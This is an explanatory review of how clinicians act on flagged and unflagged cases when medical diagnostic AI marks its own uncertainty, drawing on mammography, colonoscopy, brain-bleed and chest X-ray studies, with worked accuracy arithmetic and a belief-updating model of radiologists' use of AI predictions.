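# How clinicians act on flagged and unflagged cases when medical AI marks its own uncertainty

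## What an AI uncertainty flag is and how reader studies test it

Diagnostic AI systems take in a medical image, recording or note and return a finding for one patient, such as the probability that a mammogram shows cancer. Some also estimate how reliable that finding is. An uncertainty flag is a mark on a single case telling the clinician that the AI's output for it may be unreliable. Flags could help clinicians direct their limited attention to the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Empirical studies are needed to determine whether clinicians use flags this way and what they do with unflagged cases.

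An AI can class two screening mammograms as normal and mark only one "low confidence" when both women have cancer. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes two such cases from a study in which Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and her colleagues ran an AI model over 41,469 Dutch screening examinations. A 67-year-old woman with an invasive cancer received a malignancy score of 40, too low for recall, and an uncertainty value of 0.86, which counted as uncertain. A 52-year-old woman with ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, received a score of 30 and an uncertainty value of 0.57, which counted as certain. The scans dated from 2003 to 2018, so no radiologist saw either label at the time.

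If a radiologist had seen the AI's output on both cases, would the flag on the first have led to a closer look, and would that look have found the cancer or only taken longer? Would the lack of a flag on the second have made the radiologist less careful than usual? The second case is a confident error, meaning a wrong AI output on a case that is unflagged or has a high confidence score. Flagging could help the first woman and harm the second, and average accuracy alone would not show either effect.

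### From score to flag

A confidence score is a number, usually a percentage, that the AI attaches to its output for one case. It is different from the probability of disease, though the two are easy to confuse. A 2% probability of cancer is a confident "no", a 98% probability is a confident "yes", and the output is least certain near 50%. Entropy, −*p* log₂ *p* − (1−*p*) log₂(1−*p*), is a standard way to turn a probability *p* into a measure of uncertainty. It equals 1 when *p* is 0.5, about 0.47 when *p* is 0.9 or 0.1, and about 0.08 when *p* is 0.99 or 0.01. The developer then picks a threshold, and every case with uncertainty above it gets a flag. Verboom's team used an entropy measure from the most suspicious region of each mammogram, chose thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The AI's decisions counted as certain for 38% of examinations.

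A flag of this kind can miss errors the model makes with high confidence. If the model returns a 1% probability for a woman who has cancer, entropy is low and no flag appears. Verboom warns that neural networks tend to be overconfident. Other methods estimate uncertainty separately from the prediction. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) used the standard deviation of an X-ray model's predictions. Large errors were more common when the standard deviation was high, even among predictions with high stated confidence. The users in that experiment were AI agents, which detected errors best when they received a binary flag instead of the raw numbers, and clinicians may well respond differently.

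What clinicians see varies a good deal, and so does the meaning of an unmarked case:

- A percentage leaves the clinician to decide what counts as low. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 studies of radiologists working with AI. Eleven showed only a probability, and 15 showed probabilities together with marked regions on the image.
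- A binary warning applies the threshold for the clinician. The lung-cancer pathology tool in *Automated PD-L1 Tumor Proportion Scoring with Uncertainty-Guided Triage* (2026) selects its most uncertain slides for review and adds flags that give the reason.
- Three zones put an intermediate category between low and elevated risk. The middle zone can mean "the AI is unsure" or "this looks somewhat suspicious", and the two readings call for different actions.
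- A withheld answer replaces the finding altogether. The colonoscopy device that Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, studied in Denmark labels each polyp "adenoma" (a growth that can turn into cancer), "non-adenoma" or "no prediction". It gave no prediction for 83 of 772 polyps. In Singapore, *Real-World Assessment of the Efficacy of Computer-Assisted Diagnosis in Colonoscopy* found "no prediction" on 168 of the same device's 820 outputs.
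- A tag on sure cases reverses the scheme. In the German screening programme that Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, observed, the software tagged 59.4% of examinations in the AI group "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For another 1.5% it had an alert ready in case the radiologist saw nothing suspicious. The remaining 39% or so carried no mark, and there the lack of a mark was itself the sign of uncertainty.

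Even a diligent clinician may not benefit from a flag, because some cases are hard for everyone. Pathologists disagreed with each other more on the slides that the pathology tool selected as uncertain, and a second look at a hard slide may not produce the right answer.

### Measuring accuracy, calibration and bias

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or an AI correctly calls diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases correctly called healthy. For polyps, "diseased" means adenoma. In the study by Lagström and colleagues, the device recognised 475 of 489 adenomas (97% sensitivity) and 64 of 178 non-adenomas (36% specificity), excluding polyps with no prediction. Excluding the hard cases on which a system withholds its answer can make the system look more accurate.

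Both measures change with the threshold. Imaging Technology News (2025) reported on a mammography AI with three risk categories. When only "elevated risk" counted as positive, sensitivity was 74.4% and the AI would have recalled 14.0% of women for further tests. When "intermediate risk" counted too, the same model had a sensitivity of 94.0% and would have recalled 41.8% of women. This makes the results Zhao and colleagues pooled harder to interpret, because only one of the 23 studies stated its threshold explicitly.

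The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Verboom's data, the AUC for distinguishing cancer from healthy cases was 0.96 for examinations the AI marked certain and 0.87 for those it marked uncertain. The label was therefore informative, but the AI still performed well above chance on the uncertain cases.

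Calibration is how closely an AI's stated confidence matches how often it is right. An AI that assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 findings is overconfident if only 70 are correct. It is well calibrated if 90 are correct, but the other ten are still errors made with high confidence.

Automation bias means following an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Suppose a radiologist working alone would get 16 of 20 cases right, but gets only 9 right when the AI gives a wrong answer on all 20. The wrong advice led to seven fewer correct answers, which suggests automation bias if the AI's record did not justify so much deference. The correction rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs on which the clinician still reaches the right answer, in this case 9 out of 20, or 45%. It is the most informative measure for questions about flags, provided that researchers report it separately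 for flagged and unflagged errors.

### How a reader study works

Most of the evidence comes from reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases under different conditions. Researchers score their answers against a reference standard, such as biopsy, follow-up or an expert panel's judgment. *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (Gallas, 2022), written for the US Food and Drug Administration, gives images with and without a computer aid as one typical comparison. To isolate the effect of a flag, a study also needs a condition in which readers see the AI's findings without flags. Otherwise, any gain could come from the AI's findings rather than the flags.

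In a within-reader comparison, the same clinician reads the same cases under each condition, so differences in skill between people do not affect the result. This matters because the studies are small, with a median of 5.5 readers in the review by Zhao and colleagues. But a radiologist who remembers a scan from the first round has an advantage in the second, so researchers leave a gap between rounds, called the washout period. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read without AI first and with AI six weeks later. Washout periods in the studies reviewed by Zhao and colleagues ran from one week to six months, except in four studies that had none and let readers revise their first answer once the AI's output appeared. A between-reader comparison assigns different clinicians to different conditions, which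 avoids the memory problem but requires many more people to average out their differences.

Nearly all such studies also add extra cases of disease to their case sets, because otherwise the sets would contain too few. Eisemann and colleagues counted 6.2 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened. At that rate, the median case set in the review by Zhao and colleagues, which held about 160 images, would contain one cancer. On average, about half of the cases in the reviewed studies were cancerous.

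Enrichment changes the task because a radiologist who finds cancer in every second scan has reason to search hard in each one, while almost every scan in a screening clinic is normal. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* tested this by inserting 100 study mammograms into the ordinary workflow of 14 radiologists, where about 1% of cases were cancers. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed more of the cancers when cancers were rare. But the laboratory readers also knew they were in a study, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of prevalence from the effect of being watched.

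Knowing that they are being tested can also affect how many cases readers recall. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five readers in a laboratory recalled between 18.5% and 34.0% of cases when they could recall as many as they liked, compared with about 4% in the German programme. The study suggests that its readers knew no patient would be affected and may have expected a set enriched with cancers.

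Readers who expect to see a lot of disease will probably keep searching unflagged cases, so a laboratory study may understate how much less carefully clinicians check those cases in routine work. This is not certain, because readers with no patient at stake might also take less care.

### Acting on a warning and trusting its absence

Engineers and psychologists faced the same problem in factories and cockpits well before medical AI. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, gave students a visual detection task that resembled controlling a production plant, with an on/off warning indicator. The students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment. They found the invalid warnings hardest to ignore when the display merged the warning with the information they were judging.

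The results pointed to two kinds of trust, and Meyer (2004) based an analysis on this distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance is acting on a warning when it appears, and reliance is going without precautions when it does not. For example, if a cockpit light warns of ice in the carburettor, a pilot complies by treating the engine for ice when the light comes on, and relies on the light by not checking for ice because it is off. A radiologist complies with an uncertainty flag by looking more closely at a flagged case, and relies on it by looking less closely at an unflagged one. The parallel is imperfect because the pilot learns from the light what is wrong, whereas the radiologist learns from the flag only that the AI's advice is doubtful and still has to make the diagnosis.

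The two behaviours are also linked. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) found that false alarms affected both how people responded to alerts and their tendency to limit precautions when there was no alert. A flag that often marks cases the AI got right could therefore also change how clinicians treat unflagged cases.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, showed users how an aid's confidence changed. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion-base simulator, using a neural-network decision aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other 15 also saw continually updated information about its confidence. According to slides from the NDIA, a US defence-industry association, their display showed both the current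 level and its course over time. Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

This is good evidence that showing confidence case by case can improve decisions, but it is less clear how much of it applies to radiology. A pilot quickly finds out whether a response to icing is working and can change it, whereas a radiologist who passes a scan as normal may not learn for months whether that was right.

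A later experiment found that people made more false reports when an aid was confident and wrong, even though its confidence scores were accurate overall. *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) had 41 undergraduates look for a target in simulated radar images, each visible for one second. An aid then reported 75%, 50% or 25% confidence that a target was present, and the images contained targets at exactly those rates, so the aid was perfectly calibrated. With clear images, the students reported a target on about 18, 13 and 8 of every 24 trials, close to the true 18, 12 and 6. But on images with no target, they wrongly reported one 63% of the time when the aid showed 75% confidence, compared with 36% with no aid. Some of that increase is sensible, because leaning towards "yes" gives more correct answers when three images in four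 contain a target.

### How often studies separate right advice from wrong

A study can show how wrong AI advice affects clinicians only if it reports results separately for correct and incorrect advice, and most do not. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of what makes AI advice to clinicians more or less effective, drawn from a literature search up to May 2025. Thirteen split their analyses by whether the AI was right, and these often found that wrong advice made clinicians' diagnoses worse. Only two of the 45 tested the effect of showing clinicians how certain the AI was. One of those found better diagnostic performance overall but worse performance when the AI conveyed high certainty, which the reviewers interpreted as a possible sign of automation bias.

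The count somewhat understates the evidence from reader studies, because Jackson and colleagues required at least 30 participants and excluded 222 studies for having too few. A typical radiology reader study would be too small to qualify. The shortage of evidence from ordinary practice is harder to explain this way. Of the 45 studies, 12 used simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled, and only two took place in real clinics.

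## How many AI errors a flag can catch, and when it helps overall

Simple arithmetic shows how much harm on unflagged errors would cancel a flag's benefit on flagged errors, and therefore what a study of flags needs to measure.

### The accuracy formula

Take one group of cases, such as all the flagged ones. Let *e* be the share of them on which the AI is wrong. Let *k* be the chance that the reader is right when the AI is right, and *r* the correction rate, the chance that the reader is right when the AI is wrong. Then

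reader accuracy = (1 − *e*)·*k* + *e*·*r*

Unflagged cases have their own values of *e*, *k* and *r*. Overall accuracy is the average of each group's accuracy, weighted by its share of cases. The AI and its threshold determine *e*, while *k* and *r* depend on the readers. A flag can help only by changing what readers do.

In an invented example, an AI reads 1,000 cases and flags 200 of them. It is wrong on 60 of the flagged cases (30%) and 40 of the unflagged ones (5%). Without flags, readers have *k* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.40 on every case. With flags, they examine flagged cases more closely and trust the AI less on them. This raises *r* to 0.60 on those cases but lowers *k* to 0.92, because readers also doubt some correct outputs. They check unflagged cases less carefully, and *r* falls to 0.25 there.

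| Invented example | Cases | AI right | AI wrong | Correct readings without flags | Correct readings with flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 140 | 60 | 157.0 | 164.8 |
| Unflagged | 800 | 760 | 40 | 738.0 | 732.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 895.0 | 896.8 |

On flagged cases, readers correct 12 more errors but change 4.2 correct outputs to wrong ones, for a gain of 7.8 correct readings. On unflagged cases, they lose 6.0 correct readings. The net gain is 1.8 readings in 1,000, which raises accuracy from 89.5% to 89.7%. If a study reported only those two percentages, flags would appear to make little difference, even though readers changed their behaviour considerably on both flagged and unflagged cases.

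A slightly lower *r* on unflagged cases would also erase the gain. If *r* falls to about 0.205 instead of 0.25, the loss grows to 7.8 and the flags have no net benefit. If it falls any further, the flags do more harm than good.

The example understates the benefit of flags in one respect. A reader who relies more on the AI in unflagged cases will also overrule it less often when it is right, which it is in 760 of those 800 cases. If *k* rose from 0.95 to 0.96 in unflagged cases, readers would gain 7.6 correct readings, more than the 6.0 they lost. Relying more on the AI in these cases can therefore improve overall accuracy, but whether that is good for patients depends on which errors go uncorrected.

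There is some evidence that people put in less effort when they see confident AI predictions. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found this in an online fact-checking experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, mostly because they overrated their own information. Fact-checkers are not clinicians, but Diagnostic Imaging (2026) gave a similar warning about "clean" AI reads, based on a study of how radiologists search mammograms.

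### Choosing the threshold

Flagging more cases catches more errors, but each additional batch of flags contains fewer of them. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which studies image classifiers rather than clinicians, describes one that got 708 of 10,000 images wrong. Flagging the 10% of images with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty, would leave 281 of those errors unflagged, and flagging the most uncertain half would leave eight.

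The table below combines those counts with the invented reader values from the example above. The last column shows how many more readings are correct than with no flags.

| Share flagged | Errors flagged | Errors unflagged | AI error rate, flagged | AI error rate, unflagged | Net gain with invented readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 427 | 281 | 42.7% | 3.1% | 26.1 |
| 20% | 610 | 98 | 30.5% | 1.2% | 65.6 |
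| 30% | 665 | 43 | 22.2% | 0.6% | 56.5 |
| 50% | 700 | 8 | 14.0% | 0.2% | 9.8 |

The gain peaks when around 20% of cases are flagged and has nearly disappeared at 50%, even though the flags then cover almost every error. With these readers, a flag raises *r* from 0.25 to 0.60 but lowers *k* from 0.95 to 0.92, so it helps only if 0.35·*e* is greater than 0.03·(1 − *e*). This means the AI's chance of being wrong on the case, *e*, must be at least 8%. Going from 10% to 20% flagged adds 1,000 images, of which the classifier got 183 wrong (18.3%), well above that threshold. The next 1,000 images contain only 55 errors (5.5%), which is below it.

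Real readers' *k* and *r* would change as the threshold moved. With 50% of cases flagged, 86% of the flagged outputs would be correct, and readers would probably start to ignore the flags. Unflagged outputs would be wrong so rarely that checking them would seem pointless. Both changes would lower *r*, so the table probably makes the lower rows look better than they would be in practice.

Two uncertainty measures can leave about the same number of confident errors unflagged at one threshold and very different numbers at another. *ShiftGuard* also tested a score that combined three signals. When the least trusted 10% of images were flagged, the combined score left 286 errors unflagged, about as many as entropy. When 50% were flagged, it left 34, four times as many as entropy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of AI models that screen for retinal disease, found that setting aside uncertain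 cases could reduce errors among the rest, with substantial gains for glaucoma, but the number of cases a model could keep depended on the model and the uncertainty method.

Good calibration does not guarantee useful flags. An AI that reports 90% confidence on every case and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, yet no threshold can separate its errors from its correct outputs. For flags to be useful, confidence must tend to be higher on correct outputs than on incorrect ones. Li and Steyvers (2025) call this property metacognitive sensitivity and measure it with a separate AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

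Their model asks how well a person could do by following the AI when it is confident enough and relying on their own judgment otherwise. Let *c* be the person's accuracy alone and *θ* the AI's accuracy. Let *d* be the gap between the AI's average confidence on right and wrong outputs, measured in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. The best achievable accuracy is then

*c*·[*θ*·Φ(*z*) + (1 − *θ*)·Φ(*z* + *d*)] + *θ*·[1 − Φ(*z*)], where *z* = (logit *c* − logit *θ*)/*d* − *d*/2

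Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and logit *x* is ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The square bracket after *c* is the share of cases where the person decides alone because the AI's confidence is too low to follow. The last term counts the correct AI outputs that the person follows.

An AI that is right 75% of the time, with an AUC of 0.85 for telling its right outputs from its wrong ones, could raise the accuracy of a person who is also right 75% of the time to about 85%. An AI that is right 80% of the time but has an AUC of 0.60 would raise the same person's accuracy to about 81%. The less accurate AI is more useful because the person can better tell when to ignore it. Li and Steyvers also had 110 online participants judge which colour of dot was most common in a short animation. Participants made better decisions when the AI was better at telling its right outputs from its wrong ones (higher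 metacognitive sensitivity).

However, the formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that the person switches at exactly the right level of confidence and is as accurate on cases that are hard for the AI as on any others. The pathologists' disagreements over uncertain slides suggest that the second assumption is doubtful in medicine.

### When disease is rare

A study of brain scans shows how the value of a flag changes with the number of sick patients. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) built a monitor for commercial AI software that looks for bleeding inside the skull. Five separate models trained on the same task each give a yes or no, and the monitor rates confidence in the commercial AI's output as "increased", "similar" or "decreased" based on how many of them agree with it. A "decreased" rating works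 as an uncertainty flag. The monitor flags a reported bleed when no more than two of the five models agree, but flags a report of no bleed only when all five disagree.

The commercial AI was wrong on 592 of 2,919 scans. All five models agreed with it on 138 of those errors (23%), so a radiologist would have received those scans labelled "increased confidence". The study's totals imply that 117 of the 138 were bleeds the AI had missed. The unanimous errors mostly involved very subtle bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding, and Fang and colleagues warn that they could give clinicians false confidence.

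Fang and colleagues then weighed the benefit of flags against false alarms, meaning flagged outputs that were right all along. They resampled the scans to simulate settings in which 30%, 15% or 5% of patients had a bleed. When the AI reported a bleed, flags helped at every level. When it reported no bleed, the balance depended on prevalence:

| Patients with a bleed | Relative gain in accuracy on "no bleed" outputs | False-alarm rate |
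|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

At 5% prevalence, about 98% of the AI's "no bleed" outputs were already right, leaving few to correct. Fang and colleagues consider the flags a poor trade-off at that prevalence, and in a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) warn that loose thresholds produce needless alerts that undermine trust. But the figures amount to roughly three or four needless second looks for each missed bleed that a radiologist corrects, which seems worthwhile for a brain bleed.

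More seriously, the calculation assumes that radiologists always reach the right answer on flagged scans (*k* = 1 and *r* = 1 in the accuracy formula). No radiologist took part in the analysis, and it does not account for the possibility that radiologists might read unflagged scans less carefully.

Disease is much rarer in screening. At the German rate of 6.2 breast cancers per 1,000 women, software that called every mammogram normal would be right 99.4% of the time, and all of its errors would be missed cancers. Suppose an AI confidently misses five cancers among 10,000 women, and the correction rate on those five falls from 0.40 to 0.25. On average, fewer than one additional cancer would then go undetected. Even a tiny change in how often readers recall healthy women would hide this loss in an overall accuracy figure.

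Plain accuracy also counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall as equally bad. In the invented example, the gain of 7.8 readings and the loss of 6.0 cancel out if the average lost reading does 1.3 times as much harm as the average gained reading prevents. If the losses are mostly missed cancers and the gains are mostly avoided recalls, the flags almost certainly do more harm than good.

Rare errors also make flags hard to evaluate. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), a study of AI for brain tumours, cautions that the AUC for separating errors from successes can look too good when errors are rare. Suppose a flag catches 80% of errors and also marks 10% of correct outputs. If the AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases, nearly half of the flags mark real errors. If it is wrong on only five, about 4% do, even though the AUC may be the same.

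Showing that unflagged examinations are safe also requires a great many cases. Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, trained an AI to pick out mammograms that no radiologist would need to read. On a set of 11,913 examinations with 486 cancers, it could dismiss 14.31% of examinations when required to keep 98% of cancers for review, and 19.69% when required to keep 95%. The looser target spares radiologists about 640 more examinations but allows up to 24 missed cancers instead of nine.

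Shafie and colleagues judge safety by an upper bound on the cancer rate among dismissed examinations, set at 99% confidence. If an AI dismissed 500 examinations and none contained cancer, the bound would be 1 − 0.01^(1/500), or 9.2 cancers per 1,000, which is about the cancer rate in an ordinary screening population. That result would therefore be weak evidence that examinations the AI labels "normal" are less likely than average to contain cancer. Bringing the bound below 1 per 1,000 would take about 5,000 dismissed examinations with no cancers.

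### The Dutch screening simulation

Verboom's 41,469 Dutch examinations are enough for this kind of question. Her team used them to simulate a programme with separate thresholds for uncertainty and the malignancy score. If uncertainty was high, two radiologists read the examination, whatever its score. If uncertainty was low, the score alone decided whether to recall the woman, and no radiologist looked at the images, so *k* = 1 and *r* = 0 in the accuracy formula for these "certain" examinations.

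The AI was uncertain about 61.9% of examinations, and its AUC was 0.87 on those and 0.96 on the rest. According to AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammogram Readings Reduce Radiologist Workload, Maintain Performance*, the AI was clearly weaker than the radiologists overall. When it recalled no more healthy women than double reading did, it found 61.6% of cancers, compared with 72.3% for the two radiologists. On examinations where the AI was certain, it found 85.4% and they found 88.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The uncertainty measure therefore identified a set of examinations on which the AI performed roughly as well as two radiologists, despite being weaker overall.

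However, RSNA gives a cancer rate of 9.8 per 1,000 for examinations marked certain and 8.6 per 1,000 for those marked uncertain. A radiologist who took the lack of a flag as a sign that a woman was probably well would be misreading it.

The simulated programme detected 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 examinations, almost the same as the 6.7 and 23.9 for standard double reading. Two comparisons in *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a summary of the study, show how much the uncertainty measure contributed. An AI working alone, set to detect about as many cancers as double reading, would have recalled 52.8 women per 1,000. A programme that ignored uncertainty and sent radiologists only the examinations with the highest malignancy scores would have matched double reading only if radiologists read 91.1% of all examinations.

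The strategy would have missed one cancer that radiologists had found at screening, the 52-year-old woman's ductal carcinoma in situ, on which the AI's "no recall" counted as certain. The sign of disease was a group of calcifications, small deposits of calcium, in her right breast. Of the two radiologists who read her images without AI, one scored the breast as normal and the other as suspicious, and she was recalled only after arbitration. It is hard to imagine that seeing the AI's confident "no recall" would have helped a radiologist like the first.

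The count of one missed cancer covers only cancers that the original radiologists caught, not those that both they and the AI missed and that came to light later. At a sensitivity of 85.4%, the AI would miss about 1.4 cancers per 1,000 examinations it marked as certain, or one in every 700, compared with about 1.1 per 1,000 for double reading. A radiologist checking these examinations would see hundreds of correct outputs for each missed cancer, and could easily learn to stop checking.

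Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations that the AI was uncertain about. Flags direct readers to cases where *e* is high, but *r* may be hard to raise on many of them.

This retrospective simulation reused decisions that the radiologists had made without seeing a flag. It therefore shows how well an uncertainty measure can sort examinations, but not how radiologists respond to a flag. They might read even the uncertain examinations differently if they knew that the AI had already removed those with low uncertainty.

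Under Verboom's strategy, readers see no unflagged cases, so they can't become less careful with them. The best policy in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment was similar. The AI decided the cases it was confident about, and people decided the uncertain ones with its prediction in view. Showing them the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident cases. Many women would object to having AI alone read their mammogram, since most prefer that at least one radiologist read it. Verboom has suggested that radiologists could also review the women whom the AI recommends recalling.

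In *Reducing Mammography Workload by Nearly 40 Percent?* (Hall, 2025), senior researcher Ioannis Sechopoulos said the team's next step is a prospective study of screening in 84,000 Dutch women. If the study follows the simulated strategy, radiologists will see only the examinations the AI passes to them, so it will show how they perform on those but not how carefully they would check the rest.

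## 227 radiologists shown AI probabilities for chest X-rays

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Two of the researchers also worked on the fact-checking experiment. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. Their readings improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and got worse when the AI was uncertain.

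The radiologists saw a probability from 0 to 100 for each finding, with no warnings of any kind. X-rays with predictions in the middle of the scale are therefore this experiment's closest equivalent to flagged cases, and those with predictions close to 0 or 100 are the closest to unflagged cases.

### Four conditions and three designs

The 324 X-rays came from past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. Agarwal and colleagues had the radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: alone, with AI predictions, with clinical history, or with both. The clinical history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used.

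For each finding, the radiologists moved a slider to give the probability that it was present. If they had not ruled it out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Beforehand, they saw accuracy figures for the AI and 50 example X-rays with its predictions, and had to pass a quiz that covered what a prediction of 80% means. So they were probably better prepared to interpret the AI's predictions than many users of commercial software.

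| Design | Radiologists | X-rays per radiologist | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60, each read once | 15 different patients in each condition |
| 2 | 33 | 60, each read four times | Every patient in every condition, at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50, each read twice | First without AI, then with it |

Design 1 rules out memory effects, but no radiologist reads the same X-ray both with and without AI. In Design 2, radiologists do. Its washout period seems to have been long enough, because readings moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen but not when the radiologist had seen it only in an earlier session. In Design 3, the AI cannot influence the first reading, but a change in the second may come from looking at the X-ray again rather than from the AI.

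Five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital, each with at least ten years of experience, set the reference standard. They read all 324 X-rays with the clinical history, and a finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung that can be fluid, pus or blood) and abnormalities of the heart and the central part of the chest. Each was present in about 15% of the X-rays. Disease was far more common than in breast screening but much rarer than in a typical enriched reader study.

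### No gain on average

The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical model that combined the AI's predictions with the radiologists' readings reached 0.88, so the radiologists could have performed better by using the AI well.

When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their probabilities were 18.3% closer to the AI's, and the average gap fell from about 21 points to 17. But their average distance from the reference standard barely changed, going from 22.6 points to 22.9 with a standard error of 0.4. Clinical history, by contrast, brought readings 0.9 points (4%) closer to the standard. Radiologists also took about six seconds (about 4%) longer per patient when they had the AI's predictions.

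The flat average combines effects in opposite directions. Agarwal and colleagues divided the AI's predictions into five equal bands. Below 20%, where the AI was fairly sure that a finding was absent, seeing the prediction brought readings closer to the reference standard. Between 20% and 60%, seeing it moved readings further away and led to more wrong decisions about follow-up. Readings improved slightly between 60% and 80%, but there were too few cases to be confident of this, and even fewer above 80%.

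When the AI was uncertain, with probabilities in the middle range, radiologists working alone did better than the AI. Radiologists who saw these predictions did worse because they moved towards them instead of ignoring them. When the AI was confident, it did better alone than radiologists who could see its predictions, so they would have gained by following it more closely.

A second split, by the radiologists' own confidence, needs more caution. The AI helped when a radiologist had been unsure without it and did harm when the radiologist had been confident that a finding was absent. But as Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) explain in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, some of this pattern would appear even if the AI had no effect, because of reversion to the mean. A radiologist who does unusually well on an X-ray the first time will tend to do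 worse the second time. Sorting cases by the first reading and then measuring change from that same reading builds this tendency into the result. The split by AI prediction avoids the problem because the AI's probability for an X-ray is the same every time.

### The belief-updating equation

To explain why uncertain predictions did harm, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist combines two pieces of evidence. Let *q* be the probability the radiologist gives without AI and *p* the probability the same radiologist gives with it. The model is

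ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *b*·ln(*LR*) + *d*·ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)]

The left side is the log-odds of the final reading. Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, negative below it and positive above it, and independent pieces of evidence can be added together on this scale. The last term is the radiologist's own opinion, multiplied by a weight *d*. The middle term is the evidence from the AI, multiplied by a weight *b*. *LR* is the likelihood ratio, which is how often the AI gives this prediction when the finding is present divided by how often it does so when the finding is absent. A ratio above 1 is evidence for the finding, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it.

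A perfect reasoner would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would also use the right likelihood ratio. Because the AI and the radiologist look at the same image and may react to the same faint shadow, the right ratio compares only X-rays that the radiologist already finds equally suspicious. A radiologist who uses the ratio for X-rays in general treats the AI's evidence as independent of their own and counts the shadow twice. Agarwal and colleagues call this mistake "signal dependence neglect". They call it "automation neglect" when *b* is smaller than *d*, meaning that the radiologist gives the AI's evidence less weight than their own.

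The researchers fitted several versions of the model to 11,420 pairs of readings from Designs 2 and 3. In the best-fitting version, radiologists made both mistakes. They treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own and gave it roughly 30% as much weight (*b* = 0.26, *d* = 0.88). Statistical tests clearly rejected the versions in which radiologists allowed for the overlap between the two.

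### Why an uncertain prediction does harm

In an invented example, 15% of X-rays show an opacity. A radiologist estimates a 30% probability of an opacity on one X-ray, and the AI then shows 40%. If the AI is well calibrated, the odds of an opacity on X-rays with this prediction are 3.8 times the odds on X-rays in general, since (0.40/0.60) ÷ (0.15/0.85) = 3.8. A 40% prediction, though uncertain, is therefore by itself evidence of disease.

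Suppose this radiologist would rate 100 X-rays at 30%, and 30 of them do show an opacity. If the AI shows 40% on 40 of these X-rays, 10 with an opacity and 30 without, the right answer for those 40 is 25%, and the right likelihood ratio is (10/30) ÷ (30/70), or 0.78. The AI's 40% is then weak evidence *against* an opacity, because the AI would tend to give a higher number to an X-ray that already looks this suspicious if an opacity were there.

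The table applies the equation to this case and to one where the AI is confident. It uses the experiment's value of 0.26 for *b* and sets *d* to 1 to isolate the two mistakes.

| Invented example | Uncertain AI | Confident AI |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 30% | 20% |
| AI's prediction | 40% | 3% |
| Right answer given both | 25% | 5% |
| Radiologist underweights the AI | 29% | 14% |
| Radiologist underweights the AI and treats it as independent | 38% | 14% |

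A radiologist who only underweights the AI lowers their estimate from 30% to 29% when it should fall to 25%, which is still a small improvement. One who treats the AI as independent moves in the wrong direction, raising the estimate to 38%. When the AI is confident, both radiologists move in the right direction and reach nearly the same estimate.

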